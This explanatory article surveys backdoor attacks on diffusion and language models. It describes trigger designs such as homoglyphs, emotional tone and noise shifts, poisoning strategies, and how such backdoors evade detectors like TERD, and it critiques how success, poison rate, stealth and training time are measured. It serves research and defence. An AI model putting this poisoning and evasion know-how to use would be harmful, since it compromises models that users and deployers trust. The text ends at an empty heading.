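# Attack success, poison rate, stealth and training time in backdoor attacks on generative models

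## What a backdoor in a generative model is and what the four criteria ask of it

A generative model is a machine-learning system that produces images, text or other material. A backdoor is behaviour that somebody has trained or edited into such a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model then produces something the attacker chose in advance, called the target, but otherwise behaves as its users expect. Attackers usually install a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means adding examples that pair the trigger with the target so that the model learns to associate them.

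The idea of a backdoor comes from image classifiers. In BadNets, the classic attack, the attacker pastes a small pattern (the trigger) onto some training images and gives them a wrong label (the target). The trained classifier then assigns that label to any image containing the pattern. Triggers and targets take less familiar forms in generative models, because the output is a whole picture or a passage of text and an image generator's input is partly random noise.

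### From noise to image, with and without a trigger

Diffusion models, the family that includes the image generator Stable Diffusion, learn to make images by learning to remove noise from them. During training, software takes a real image x₀, draws random noise ε and mixes the two. At step t the mixture is

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where ᾱₜ shrinks from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, often a thousand steps on. By then practically nothing of the image survives. A neural network receives the mixture and the step number and estimates the noise that went in. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error of that estimate, and this error is the training loss. Generation then runs the steps backwards. It starts from pure noise, subtracts a little of what the network estimates to be noise, and repeats until a clean image remains. In a text-to-image model the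 network also receives the user's prompt, which a separate network, the text encoder, has turned into a list of numbers.

*How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) showed how an attacker can make this process also produce an image of the attacker's choice. Ordinary starting noise averages zero at every pixel. The paper's attack, BadDiffusion, adds a trigger image to that noise, which shifts the average. In one example, the model generates faces, the trigger is a pair of eyeglasses and the target is a picture of a cat. Each poisoned training example pairs the cat, as the clean image, with noise centred on an image that has the glasses pasted in. The network therefore learns to turn ordinary noise into a face, and noise containing the glasses into the same cat every time, regardless of the rest of the noise.

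Most people who use an image generator type a prompt and never touch the starting noise. Other attacks put the trigger in the prompt. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) replaces the Latin letter o with the Cyrillic о, which looks identical on screen. It retrains only the text encoder, so that a prompt containing the Cyrillic letter produces the same numbers as a quite different prompt chosen by the attacker. The image network is unchanged and draws what those numbers describe. *BlackMirror* (2026), which presents a detector for such models, gives "a phôto of a dog" as an example of a prompt with a trigger, in this case the accented letter. It also lists the ordinary words "kitty" and "latte" as triggers of another attack.

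In language models, the trigger can be a word, a phrase or a less specific feature of the prompt. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) uses the prompt's emotional tone. The model gives the attacker's prepared response to prompts written in that tone and answers other prompts normally. A filter that searches for odd characters or rare words won't detect this trigger.

### The four criteria and the "quadrilemma"

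In June 2026 Truong and Le set out four criteria for judging a backdoor attack on a diffusion model. Attack performance is how reliably the trigger produces the target. It is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs whose output counts as the target under a stated rule. The poison rate is the share of training examples that contain both the trigger and the target. Stealth is how well the backdoor evades defences and how normal the model's images remain when the trigger is absent. Time complexity is how long the attack takes, measured in practice by the number of epochs (full passes over the training data) the attacker needs.

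Truong and Le argue that the four criteria conflict. The more poisoned examples a model trains on, and the more often it trains on them, the more strongly it associates the trigger with the target. An attacker who wants a high success rate therefore raises the poison rate and trains for longer. The extra poison makes the attack less practical, the extra epochs take time, and both make the backdoor easier for defences to detect. If the attacker shortens the training, the success rate falls. Truong and Le call this a "quadrilemma" and offer their own attack, TooBad, as a solution.

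The argument sets attack success against a low poison rate, short training and stealth. It does not show that all four conflict with one another, as the name suggests they do. On this reasoning, an attacker who reduces the poison or the training should also become harder to detect, so the argument gives no reason to think that stealth conflicts with either. A low poison rate and short training do conflict in one respect, because for a given success rate, an attacker with fewer poisoned examples may have to show them to the model more often.

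The word is Truong and Le's own, and by early October 2026 there was no sign that other researchers had adopted it. Parts of the reasoning are older. Truong and Le's earlier *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) reported that a higher poison rate generally raises the success rate but also helps the defender. Two existing defences, TERD and Elijah, had difficulty reconstructing the trigger from a suspect model at poison rates around 10%, and all three defences in the comparison improved as the rate rose. *Parasite* (2025), a paper on hiding triggers inside images, treats the poison rate as a measure of how practical an attack is.

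More recent advice adds the threat model, meaning what the attacker can and cannot do, to the four criteria. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), a measurement study of stealth, recommends that every evaluation state it alongside the poison rate and the success rate. The study also asks researchers to specify whether they measured stealth in the input, the model's internal features, its parameters or the behaviour of a defence. It adds that an attack that leaves few traces but seldom works should not count as a stealthy success. The threat model matters at least as much as the other criteria, because a 5% poison rate can be a heavy burden or none at all, depending on who is doing the poisoning.

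### Three attackers

| Attacker | Attack success | Poison rate | Stealth | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor of training data | Has to survive training that someone else designs | Binds hardest | In the data first, then in the finished model | Outside the attacker's control |
| Fine-tuning service | Service can test and repeat | Hardly binds unless the client audits the run | In normal output; the client may never see the model's parameters | Service pays for any extra work |
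| Publisher of a model | Publisher can test and repeat before release | Binds only through image quality and detectability | In normal output and in parameters that anyone can inspect | A computing cost |

The contributor is the weakest of the three. In the scenario of *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, the attacker sells or donates a small fraction of the data on which a victim fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further for a particular use). The attacker cannot change the model's design, the training settings or the prompts that users later type. The attacker can act only through the contributed examples, which somebody may inspect before training starts. Short training does not count as an achievement here, because the victim decides how many epochs to run and the model has to learn the backdoor within them.

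The poison rate is nearly all that matters for this attacker. *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an earlier attack that needs a 5% poison rate to reach an 85% success rate, and notes that leading diffusion models train on millions or billions of samples. At a 5% poison rate, the attacker would have to plant 50,000 images in a training set of one million, or 50 million in a set of one billion. Few outsiders could plant that many, especially without being noticed.

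A contributor can also achieve less against a diffusion model than the cat and the eyeglasses suggest. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2024) poisoned only the data, as in BadNets, and kept the ordinary training procedure. They pasted a pattern onto images of other things, captioned them as garbage trucks, and trained Stable Diffusion on a ten-class dataset with a 10% poison rate. When prompted for a garbage truck, the model drew some other object with the pattern in 54% of cases, a garbage truck with the pattern in about 19%, and a normal garbage truck in about 26%. Its images for other prompts kept their quality. The attack does real damage, but it gives the attacker less control than a hidden trigger that produces one chosen picture, because anyone who asks for a garbage truck sets it off. The 10% poison rate also makes the attack look somewhat more efficient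 than it was, because all the poison was under one of ten classes' captions, so about half of the training images captioned as garbage trucks were poisoned.

A fine-tuning service is in a much stronger position. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a client who gives a cloud provider a dataset and training settings and gets back access to a tuned model. If the model is proprietary, the client never receives its parameters and so cannot run any test that requires them. A dishonest or compromised provider can add whatever examples it likes, so the poison rate scarcely limits it. Concern about such providers predates today's generators. Schneier on Security's *Undetectable Backdoors in Machine-Learning Models* (2022) quotes the abstract of a theoretical paper, which claims that a training service can plant a backdoor that no observer with limited computing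 power can find without a secret key. That result is for classifiers, and extending it to image or text generators would require further proof.

Because inspecting the finished model may fail, Jin and colleagues propose a system, AFTUNE, that lets the client check the training itself. The provider records cryptographic fingerprints of the model's internal state at intervals during training. Afterwards the client picks some stretches at random, and a protected area of the provider's hardware recomputes them and compares the results. Under such an audit, even a small amount of poison is a detectable breach if it falls in a sampled stretch. The length of the manipulation would also matter again, because the client is more likely to pick a tampered stretch if there are more of them. Without an audit, the provider needs only a backdoor that works reliably and output that looks normal.

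The publisher trains a model, or modifies an existing one, and puts it online for others to download. Chou and colleagues built BadDiffusion around this case, which they call an "outsourced training attack". The attacker may alter the data, the training settings and the loss. The user downloads the model, checks the quality of its images and accepts it if they are as good as advertised. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) assumes the same complete control over a language model before release. Its trigger is a fixed instruction that makes the model repeat private queries from data a later user has fine-tuned it on, so the backdoor also has to survive that fine-tuning.

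A malicious publisher can often make a backdoor more reliable by poisoning more of the training data. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) tested attacks by publishers of downloadable models that applications use to make decisions; one genuine model of this family had over 900 downloads in a month. Under one of two training methods, raising the poison rate from 5% to 10% increased the success rate from 76.1% to 92.9% with the trigger "cf" and from 89.0% to 100% with "james bond". Success also rose for both triggers under the other method. Overall accuracy was 84.0% in the original model and above 90% in every poisoned version, so a user who checked only that figure would have preferred the backdoored model.

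### Whose feasibility a low poison rate improves

Researchers commonly defend low poison rates by arguing that an attack that needs less poison is easier to carry out. This is clearly true for the contributor, but the contributor cannot carry out most of the well-known attacks on diffusion models at any poison rate. Pan and colleagues compared five of these attacks, including BadDiffusion, its successor VillanDiffusion and the Cyrillic-letter attack. All five changed the training loss, and three also changed the sampling process by which the model generates images. Pan and colleagues consider such conditions impractical.

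The changed loss matters in BadDiffusion because it has one formula for clean examples and another for poisoned ones, so whoever runs the training has to know which examples are poisoned and apply the right formula to each. The trigger is also in the noise, which the training software draws afresh and which no image file in a dataset contains. An attacker who only slips files into someone else's dataset can't arrange either of these things. An attacker who can arrange both already controls the dataset, and can poison 10% of the examples as easily as 0.5%. Training for fewer epochs helps this attacker, though perhaps not much at the scale of the usual experiments, where 50 epochs on small images took Truong and Le about two hours.

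Even a publisher can set the poison rate too high. In *Parasite*, attack success and image quality held up from a 5% poison rate until the rate reached 45%, where quality degraded badly and the model sometimes failed to produce an image. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of language models that secretly call software tools, found that the backdoor is no longer hidden when poisoned examples outnumber clean ones, because clean examples teach the model to withhold the behaviour when the trigger is absent. Both limits are far above the 5% or 10% poison rates usually used to compare attacks on diffusion models.

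A low poison rate can still help a publisher if it leaves fainter traces in the finished model or does less harm to normal images. These claims about stealth and quality need evidence from detectors and from the images themselves, because the difficulty of sneaking files into a billion-image dataset does not support either one.

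## How attack success, poison rate, stealth and training time are measured

Researchers measure each of the four criteria in several ways, and the choice of measure can decide which of two attacks looks better. Two papers may both report a 90% success rate at a 5% poison rate but define success and stealth differently and calculate the 5% from different totals.

### Attack success

Success is easiest to measure when the target is a single picture, like BadDiffusion's cat. The mean squared error (MSE) compares a generated image ŷ with the target y at each of their n pixel values:

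MSE(y, ŷ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

A perfect copy has an MSE of 0. For other copies, the MSE depends on the range the software uses for brightness. If values run from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, every difference doubles and the MSE quadruples, although the pictures are the same.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images x and y:

SSIM(x, y) = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

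Here μ is an image's average brightness, σ² is its variance, σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two images, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the denominator away from zero. Software usually calculates SSIM over small windows and averages the results. Two identical images have an SSIM of 1.

An average MSE or SSIM doesn't show how often an attack works, because ten mediocre copies can have the same average as nine perfect copies and one complete failure. The attack success rate (ASR) counts instead. Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, treat an output as a success if its MSE is below a threshold φ. For N triggered outputs,

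ASR = (1/N) · Σⱼ 1[MSE(y, ŷⱼ) < φ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not.

The ASR for the same set of outputs can depend heavily on φ. Suppose ten triggered outputs have MSEs of 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.004, 0.006, 0.012, 0.015, 0.018, 0.09 and 0.12. With φ = 0.01, five outputs count as successes and the ASR is 50%. With φ = 0.02, eight count and the ASR is 80%.

Papers also apply the threshold to different quantities. *BadRSSD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on diffusion models that also learn general-purpose image features. It calls the attack as a whole successful only if the error on triggered inputs and the image quality on normal ones both meet preset limits. Its supplement defines ASR as the share of outputs whose SSIM with the target exceeds a threshold. This ASR could differ from VillanDiffusion's for the same images.

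A failed attack can still score well on MSE and SSIM. *TooBad* (Truong and Le, 2026) tested two older attacks, VillanDiffusion and UIBDiffusion, at poison rates below 5%. When triggered, the models produced black images with stray artifacts. These images had abnormally low MSEs and high SSIMs, so the paper marked the values as invalid.

An all-black image can score well on both MSE and SSIM if the target is mostly black. Suppose 95% of a target's pixels are black (0) and the rest are white (1). An all-black image is wrong at only 5% of the pixels, so its MSE is 0.05. A washed-out but recognisable copy, with black pixels at 0.25 and white ones at 0.75, has a worse MSE of 0.0625. SSIM is exactly 1 in any window where both images are black, because the averages, variances and covariance are all zero and only the constants remain. A sensible φ therefore has to be lower than the error of an all-black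 image.

#### When the target is an object or a style

Many attacks on text-to-image models have no single target picture. An attacker who wants a cat wherever the prompt asks for a dog will accept any cat, so a person or program has to judge whether each image contains one. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) standardises this judgement in a benchmark of nine attacks and four defences. It sorts targets by type (a fixed image, a patch pasted into the image, a replaced object or an added style) and assigns measures to each type. For every attack, it reports behaviour with and without the trigger, running time and use of poisoned data.

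When the target is not a fixed image, Lin and colleagues ask GPT-4o, which can read images, yes-or-no questions about each picture. One question is whether the target is present, and the answers give the ASR. The other questions cover everything else in the prompt. If the prompt was "a young man holding a cat on the street" and the attack replaces cats, they cover the man, his youth and the street. The share of these other questions answered "yes" is the preservation success rate.

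The table gives their results for five attacks that turn dogs into cats. The Rickrolling attack retrains the text encoder. Textual Inversion and DreamBooth are personalisation techniques, which normally teach a model a new subject from a few pictures. EvilEdit changes some of the model's parameters directly, and BadT2I trains the image network.

| Attack | ASR judged by an image classifier | ASR judged by GPT-4o | Rest of prompt preserved | Running time | Poisoned examples |
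|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 95.4% | 96.8% | 5.5% | 4.8 minutes | 25,600 |
| Textual Inversion | 76.3% | 88.7% | 30.3% | 39 minutes | 6 |
| DreamBooth | 43.3% | 51.3% | 60.2% | 44 minutes | 6 |
| EvilEdit | 37.1% | 61.1% | 85.3% | 17 seconds | 0 |
| BadT2I | 24.8% | 40.3% | 82.2% | 3.8 hours | 500 |

Lin and colleagues point out that no attack is best on every measure. The ranking also depends on whether the classifier or GPT-4o judges the images. DreamBooth has a higher ASR than EvilEdit with the classifier, but a lower one with GPT-4o. GPT-4o gave a higher ASR than the classifier in all five cases. Lin and colleagues think this is because GPT-4o takes more of the image into account, and they note that the classifier's fixed labels are often too fine-grained for a target such as "cat". This is plausible, but the higher score isn't necessarily more accurate. People would have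 to label the same images to show which judge is right.

Rickrolling's ASR is close to perfect, but its images preserve only 5.5% of the rest of the prompt, because the attack replaces the user's prompt with the attacker's. A user who asks for a dog on a beach and gets a cat in an unrelated scene will probably notice. Ranked by ASR alone, Rickrolling would be far above EvilEdit, which usually preserves the rest of the scene.

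Results also depend on the test prompts. Pan and colleagues tested their data-only attack on Stable Diffusion with prompts of the form "A photo of a garbage truck". Lin and colleagues tested the same method with longer and more varied descriptions. Its ASR was 34.1%, and images from normal prompts contained only 19.5% of the requested content. BadT2I's version for pasted patches had an ASR of 99.6%, and its images from normal prompts contained 84.5% of the requested content. Lin and colleagues suggest that the simpler prompts made the data-only attack look better than it would be in practice.

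#### False triggers and missing baselines

For language models, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ELBA-Bench*, complain that existing benchmarks focus on ASR and overlook stealth and performance on clean inputs. Their benchmark covers 12 attacks, 12 models and 18 datasets. It adds measures including a false trigger rate, which is the share of inputs with a false trigger that still produce the target.

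This addition reveals a large difference between two attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, VPI and CBA, tested on a dataset of tweets. Both had an ASR of 100%, and the model's accuracy on clean tweets was 91.5% after one and 92.5% after the other. But the false trigger rate was 10.5% for VPI and 99% for CBA. A backdoor that responds to almost any false trigger is much easier to set off by accident, and neither ASR nor clean accuracy measures this.

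An ASR also needs a baseline, because a model without a backdoor sometimes produces the target anyway. In the same benchmark, a BadNets-style attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat had an ASR of 51.5% on film reviews, 27.4% on news topics and 7.9% on encyclopedia entries. These tasks have two, four and 14 possible labels, so if the labels are equally common, a clean classifier would give the target label in 50%, 25% and 7% of cases. The 51.5% ASR is close to its baseline, so the backdoor probably hardly works on film reviews. Running the clean model on the same triggered inputs would show whether it does.

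### Poison rate and poison count

The poison rate is the share of the training set that is poisoned, while the poison count is the number of poisoned examples. CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs used in many of these experiments, has 50,000 training images, so a 10% poison rate means 5,000 poisoned images and 0.5% means 250. In a training set of one billion images, the same 250 would give a poison rate of 0.000025%. A reader needs both figures because it isn't obvious in advance whether the effect on the model depends on the share or the number.

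A poison rate is ambiguous even when given as a percentage, because an attacker can either replace clean examples or add poisoned ones. Replacing 90% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images leaves 5,000 clean. Adding 45,000 poisoned images, which is also 90% of the original size, leaves all 50,000 clean images, and the poison makes up only 47% of the enlarged set. When Lin and colleagues raised the poison rate from 10% to 90%, the quality of normal images got considerably worse under BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion, which alter existing data. Under TrojDiff, which adds data, neither image quality nor the error on the target changed much. They suspect that the attacks' different ways of poisoning the data explain these results.

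In *VillanDiffusion*, Chou and colleagues express the poison rate through the training loss. Each example i in a dataset D has a clean weight, which determines whether training uses it to teach normal behaviour, and a backdoor weight ηₚⁱ, which determines whether training uses it to teach the backdoor. The weights are 0 or 1, and

poison rate = Σᵢ ηₚⁱ / |D|

where |D| is the number of examples. If every example has one weight set to 1 and the other to 0, this is the ordinary poison rate. In their text-to-image experiments, however, Chou and colleagues set both weights to 1 for every example. The formula then gives 100%, and Lin and colleagues list the attack at 100% beside four others at 10%. But the training still teaches normal behaviour with every example, so this 100% is quite unlike a dataset from which the attacker has removed all clean images.

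Counts can also be hard to compare, because the examples may be of different kinds. Rickrolling's 25,600 examples in the table above are text and may well be easier to produce than BadT2I's 500 pairs of images and captions.

### Four kinds of stealth

Papers use "stealth" for how hard an attack is to notice in the model's normal output, the trigger, the poisoned data or the finished model. An attack may be well hidden in one of these and easy to notice in another.

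#### Normal output

Utility is the quality of what the model produces without the trigger. For images, the usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A pretrained image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of features. The FID then compares the features of a set of real images (r) with those of a set of generated ones (g):

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

The first term is the squared distance between the average features μ. The second compares the covariance matrices Σ, which describe how the features vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike. The score is only meaningful when compared with the clean model's FID on the same dataset, and both should be calculated with the same number of images, because small samples tend to raise the score.

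The FID describes a whole set of images, so it can miss rare cases where the target appears without the trigger. If one in a thousand images generated without the trigger is the attacker's cat, the FID will barely change, but a user who sees the cat may well become suspicious. Researchers can check for this by applying their success test to inputs without the trigger. Chou and colleagues did this for prompts and found that the model drew the target about equally often with and without the trigger word when adding the word hardly changed the text encoder's representation of the prompt.

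#### The trigger

For a trigger in the image or noise, researchers may report the largest change to any pixel or the number of pixels changed. For text, Liu and colleagues measure the change in meaning and the change in perplexity. Perplexity is higher when a language model assigns a passage a lower probability.

An attack with an invisible trigger can still degrade a model's normal output. BackdoorDM includes InviBackdoor, whose trigger is designed to be hard to see. Its FID on CIFAR-10 was 58.2, whereas three attacks with visible triggers had FIDs between 13.5 and 19.7. Its error on the target was also the highest of the four. A user might find nothing wrong with the noise but could still notice the poor quality of ordinary pictures.

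SSIM is especially confusing because it can measure either attack success or stealth. The supplement to *BadRSSD* uses it both ways. One passage compares the triggered output with the target image, so a high value means that the attack works. Another compares poisoned samples with clean ones, so a high value means that the poison is hard to see. Most papers use SSIM only to measure attack success, but a reader who finds "SSIM 0.95" in a table still has to check which two images it compares.

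#### The data and the finished model

A detector may examine individual samples, either before training or when a user submits them, or it may examine the finished model. In both cases it sorts items into suspicious and unsuspicious ones. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned or backdoored items that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean items that it flags by mistake:

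TPR = TP / (TP + FN)

FPR = FP / (FP + TN)

TP counts the bad items that the detector catches, and FN counts the bad items it misses. FP counts the clean items it flags, and TN counts the clean items it passes. Some papers report the true negative rate, which is 1 − FPR.

A TPR (often called the "detection rate") means little without the FPR, because a detector that flags every model has a TPR of 100%. For example, if a website hosts 1,000 models and 10 contain backdoors, a detector with a TPR of 90% catches nine of them. If its FPR is 1%, it also flags about ten clean models, so roughly half of its warnings are correct. With the same TPR but an FPR of 20%, it flags 198 clean models, and only about 4% of its warnings are correct.

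One remedy is to compare TPRs at a fixed FPR. Wang and colleagues do this for DisDet, a detector that looks for statistical differences between clean and poisoned samples. At an FPR of 1%, it detected 85% to 87% of poisoned samples from BadDiffusion and TrojDiff, but only 8.7% of those from BadRSSD. They report that TERD, another detector, had TPRs of 4.3% to 6.7% against BadRSSD and true negative rates of 96% to 97%. TERD therefore also flagged 3% to 4% of clean samples, so it barely distinguished them from poisoned ones.

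Results for the same detector and attack can vary between laboratories. Against BadDiffusion, Wang and colleagues found that TERD caught between 77% and 85% of poisoned samples, while Lin and colleagues found that it caught every poisoned sample and flagged no clean ones. A report that an attack evades TERD therefore applies to the setting tested, and a fair comparison needs a known attack tested in that same setting.

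Truong and Le report accuracy and TPR, but not FPR, for three detectors that examine finished models. For TooBad, every value is 0%. Accuracy normally counts both the clean cases a detector passes and the bad ones it catches, so 0% would mean that each detector flagged every clean case and missed every backdoored one. A lack of clean cases in the test wouldn't explain the zeros, because accuracy and TPR would then always be equal, and one detector has an accuracy of 32% and a TPR of 15% for VillanDiffusion. Truong and Le may be using "accuracy" in some other sense. The TPR zeros still suggest that TooBad escaped detection, but they don't show how well the detectors were working.

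Some defences try to remove a backdoor as well as find it. They are evaluated by the change in ASR or MSE on triggered inputs and in FID on normal ones. Surviving a removal attempt is a kind of robustness and shouldn't count as stealth, because a defender who has found a backdoor can delete the model.

### Training time

Researchers usually give training time in epochs, and an epoch is as long as the dataset. Training doesn't take in the whole dataset at once. It processes a small batch of examples, adjusts the model, and moves on to the next batch. Each adjustment is a gradient step, so

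gradient steps = epochs × (dataset size / batch size)

The number of epochs alone is a poor measure of training time, as the experiments in *VillanDiffusion* show. On CIFAR-10, Chou and colleagues trained for 100 epochs in batches of 128, which is about 39,000 steps. On CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 larger photographs of celebrities, they trained for 1,500 epochs in batches of 16, or about 2.8 million steps. The second run had 15 times as many epochs and 72 times as many steps, but processed only nine times as many images. In their text-to-image experiments, they fixed the number of steps at 50,000 with one example per batch, which is about 67 epochs on a set of 833 Pokémon pictures and less than two on a set of captioned celebrity photographs.

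A number of epochs that is enough for one dataset can be far too small for another. Lin and colleagues ran BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion on CelebA-HQ for 50 epochs with a poison rate of 50%. Both attacks reproduced the target badly, and Lin and colleagues suggested that the attacks might need more epochs. Chou and colleagues had reported success on the same dataset with a poison rate of only 20%, after training for 1,500 epochs.

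Steps are more comparable than epochs, but a step takes longer if the batch, the images or the model are larger. Running time on named hardware reflects these differences. Lin and colleagues ran every attack in their benchmark on the same type of graphics processor, an Nvidia RTX A6000. At a 10% poison rate on CIFAR-10, BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion each took 67 minutes, InviBackdoor nine hours and TrojDiff 23 hours. Running time is also the only one of these units that suits EvilEdit, which edits the model in 17 seconds and has no epochs. But running times are hard to compare between papers because the hardware differs. Chou and colleagues used a Tesla V100, Wang and colleagues an A100, and Truong and Le a newer version of the A6000.

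The total time should also include work done before training. TooBad first searches for an effective trigger, which takes about five minutes on CIFAR-10. Truong and Le call this negligible compared with the two hours it takes to train for 50 epochs, and they plot their results against epochs alone. But they also claim that TooBad needs only three to five epochs, which would take 7 to 12 minutes at the same speed. The search then adds between 40% and 70% to the training time. TooBad is still much faster than a two-hour attack, but plotting against epochs alone exaggerates the difference.

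### What a paper has to report

Evidence for a trade-off has to come from measurements of the same model. If a paper takes its success rate from a model with 5% poison and its detection result from one with 0.5%, it hasn't shown that any single attack is both reliable and hard to detect. When Truong and Le compare utility with attack performance, they give both the FID and the MSE for each backdoored model. Papers should report all four criteria this way. To test whether two criteria conflict, researchers also have to change one setting at a time. If they introduce a new trigger, lower the poison rate and shorten training all at once, they can't tell which change caused any improvement.

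Averages also need a measure of spread. Wang and colleagues averaged five runs of each experiment, and Truong and Le averaged three. Chou and colleagues ran most experiments three times, but had the resources to run several larger ones only once. A difference of a few percentage points between single runs may be due to chance.

At a minimum, a reader needs the following to check the claim:

- what the attacker can control, including the training data, the loss and the length of training
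- the exact rule for a success, with its threshold and pixel scale or its judge, the number of outputs tested, and the clean model's score under the same rule
- the poison rate and the poison count, and whether the poisoned examples replaced clean ones or came on top of them
- the utility of the backdoored model beside that of a clean model with the same further training, and how often the target appears without the trigger
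- which kind of stealth the paper tested, with true and false positive rates for any detector, measured on clean as well as poisoned items
- the dataset size, batch size, epochs and gradient steps, and the total time on named hardware, including any search for a trigger
- the number of runs and how much their results varied

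## Why more poison and longer training strengthen a backdoor

A model that trains on a partly poisoned dataset learns two tasks at once: its ordinary task, and producing the target when the trigger is present. If poisoned examples make up a share p of the dataset, the training loss is

L(θ) = (1 − p) · L_clean(θ) + p · L_backdoor(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L_clean is the average loss on clean examples and L_backdoor is the average loss on poisoned ones. In plain gradient descent, each step changes the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, so the average step mixes the two tasks in the same proportions:

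average change in θ = −(learning rate) · [(1 − p) · ∇L_clean + p · ∇L_backdoor]

The symbol ∇ is the gradient, which describes how the loss changes with each parameter. At a 5% poison rate, poisoned examples have 5% of the weight in the average step, and doubling the rate doubles that weight. The effect on the model also depends on the size of the gradients. A model that gets the target badly wrong usually has a large gradient on poisoned examples. Once it reproduces the target well, that gradient is close to zero, whatever the poison rate.

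*GoodDiffusion* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of loss to diffusion models that turn one image into another. Its backdoor protects copyright by making the model produce a good image only if the input contains a secret signature, and a warning picture otherwise. Each training step uses inputs either with or without the signature, chosen at random with a fixed probability, so the two tasks are mixed only on average over many steps.

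### Poisoned exposures

Longer training means more of these steps. Rate and time can be combined in one number, poisoned exposures, which is how many times training processes a poisoned example:

poisoned exposures = p × dataset size × epochs

At a 5% poison rate, a dataset of 50,000 images contains 2,500 poisoned images. Training for 50 epochs processes each of them 50 times, which gives 2,500 × 50 = 125,000 exposures. A 10% poison rate for 25 epochs gives the same total, and so does 0.5% for 500 epochs. If only the number of exposures mattered, an attacker could always make up for a lower poison rate with proportionally longer training.

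Researchers sometimes hold the number of exposures per trigger constant to make a comparison fair. In one experiment, *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) fine-tuned image classifiers on 12, 24 or 48 possible triggers. Every step used 256 triggered images with randomly chosen triggers, so having more triggers meant each appeared less often. Training for 750, 1,500 and 3,000 steps respectively gave each trigger about 16,000 exposures. The longest run still processed four times as many clean images as the shortest, so the runs were not fully matched.

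The count leaves out the learning rate. Doubling it makes the same exposure move the parameters about twice as far. The learning rate on clean data matters too. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) studied this in federated learning, where many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server combines the results. When the honest participants' learning rate rose from 0.05 to 0.5, the backdoor's peak success rate fell by 13 percentage points and its measured lifespan fell by up to 80%.

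Batch composition may also matter. In random batches of 128, a 5% poison rate puts about six poisoned examples in each batch. At 0.5%, more than half of the batches contain none, and training on those batches can undo some of what the model has learned about the trigger. The same number of exposures could therefore have less effect if spread over a longer run.

Clean examples can also help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on small sets of poisoned examples, which sometimes failed to produce a backdoor. The same examples produced a reliable backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. When all the training examples are poisoned, the data doesn't show whether the target output depends on the trigger or on something else about the task. Clean examples show that it depends on the trigger. Adding them lowers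 the poison rate without changing the number of poisoned examples, so here the backdoor became more reliable as the rate fell.

### Why a faint trigger needs more poison

More exposures can help a model learn to distinguish triggered inputs from ordinary ones, but they don't make the inputs themselves more different. If the trigger is faint, even a perfectly trained model can't reliably distinguish them. The following calculation is an idealised illustration and does not come from any of the papers.

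Suppose that ordinary inputs are pure noise with the distribution N(0, I), in which every pixel value is an independent random draw with mean 0 and variance 1. A trigger δ shifts the mean, so triggered inputs have the distribution N(δ, I). The trigger's length, ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. An ideal model knows both distributions and the poison rate. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x came from a poisoned example are

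odds = p/(1 − p) · exp(δ·x − ‖δ‖²/2)

A triggered input is δ plus noise. The noise adds nothing to δ·x on average, so δ·x is typically ‖δ‖², and the odds for a typical triggered input are

odds = p/(1 − p) · exp(‖δ‖²/2)

At a 5% poison rate, the ideal model assigns odds of about 0.4 to 1 that an input with a trigger of length 2 is poisoned, so the input is still more likely to be ordinary. With a trigger of length 4, the odds are about 157 to 1. A diffusion model minimises squared error, so its best estimate is an average of the ordinary answer and the backdoor's answer, weighted by these odds. With the trigger of length 2, the backdoor's answer gets only about 28% of the weight.

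The table shows the poison rate at which a typical triggered input has even odds.

| Trigger length | Poison rate for even odds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 3 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.03% |

Even the longest of these triggers could be invisible. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). A trigger of length 4 spread evenly over them changes each value by only 0.07, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The ideal model can detect the trigger by adding up the evidence from every pixel. Real networks do this less well, so they may need a longer trigger or more poison.

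The number of epochs doesn't appear in the formula. Longer training can bring a real network closer to the ideal odds but cannot improve those odds. More training can therefore make up for less poison while the network is still learning to recognise the trigger, but not if the trigger is too faint for the poison rate. The attacker then needs a stronger trigger or more poison. An attacker who controls the loss could also give the poisoned examples more weight, which has the same effect as raising p.

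### What statistical theory adds

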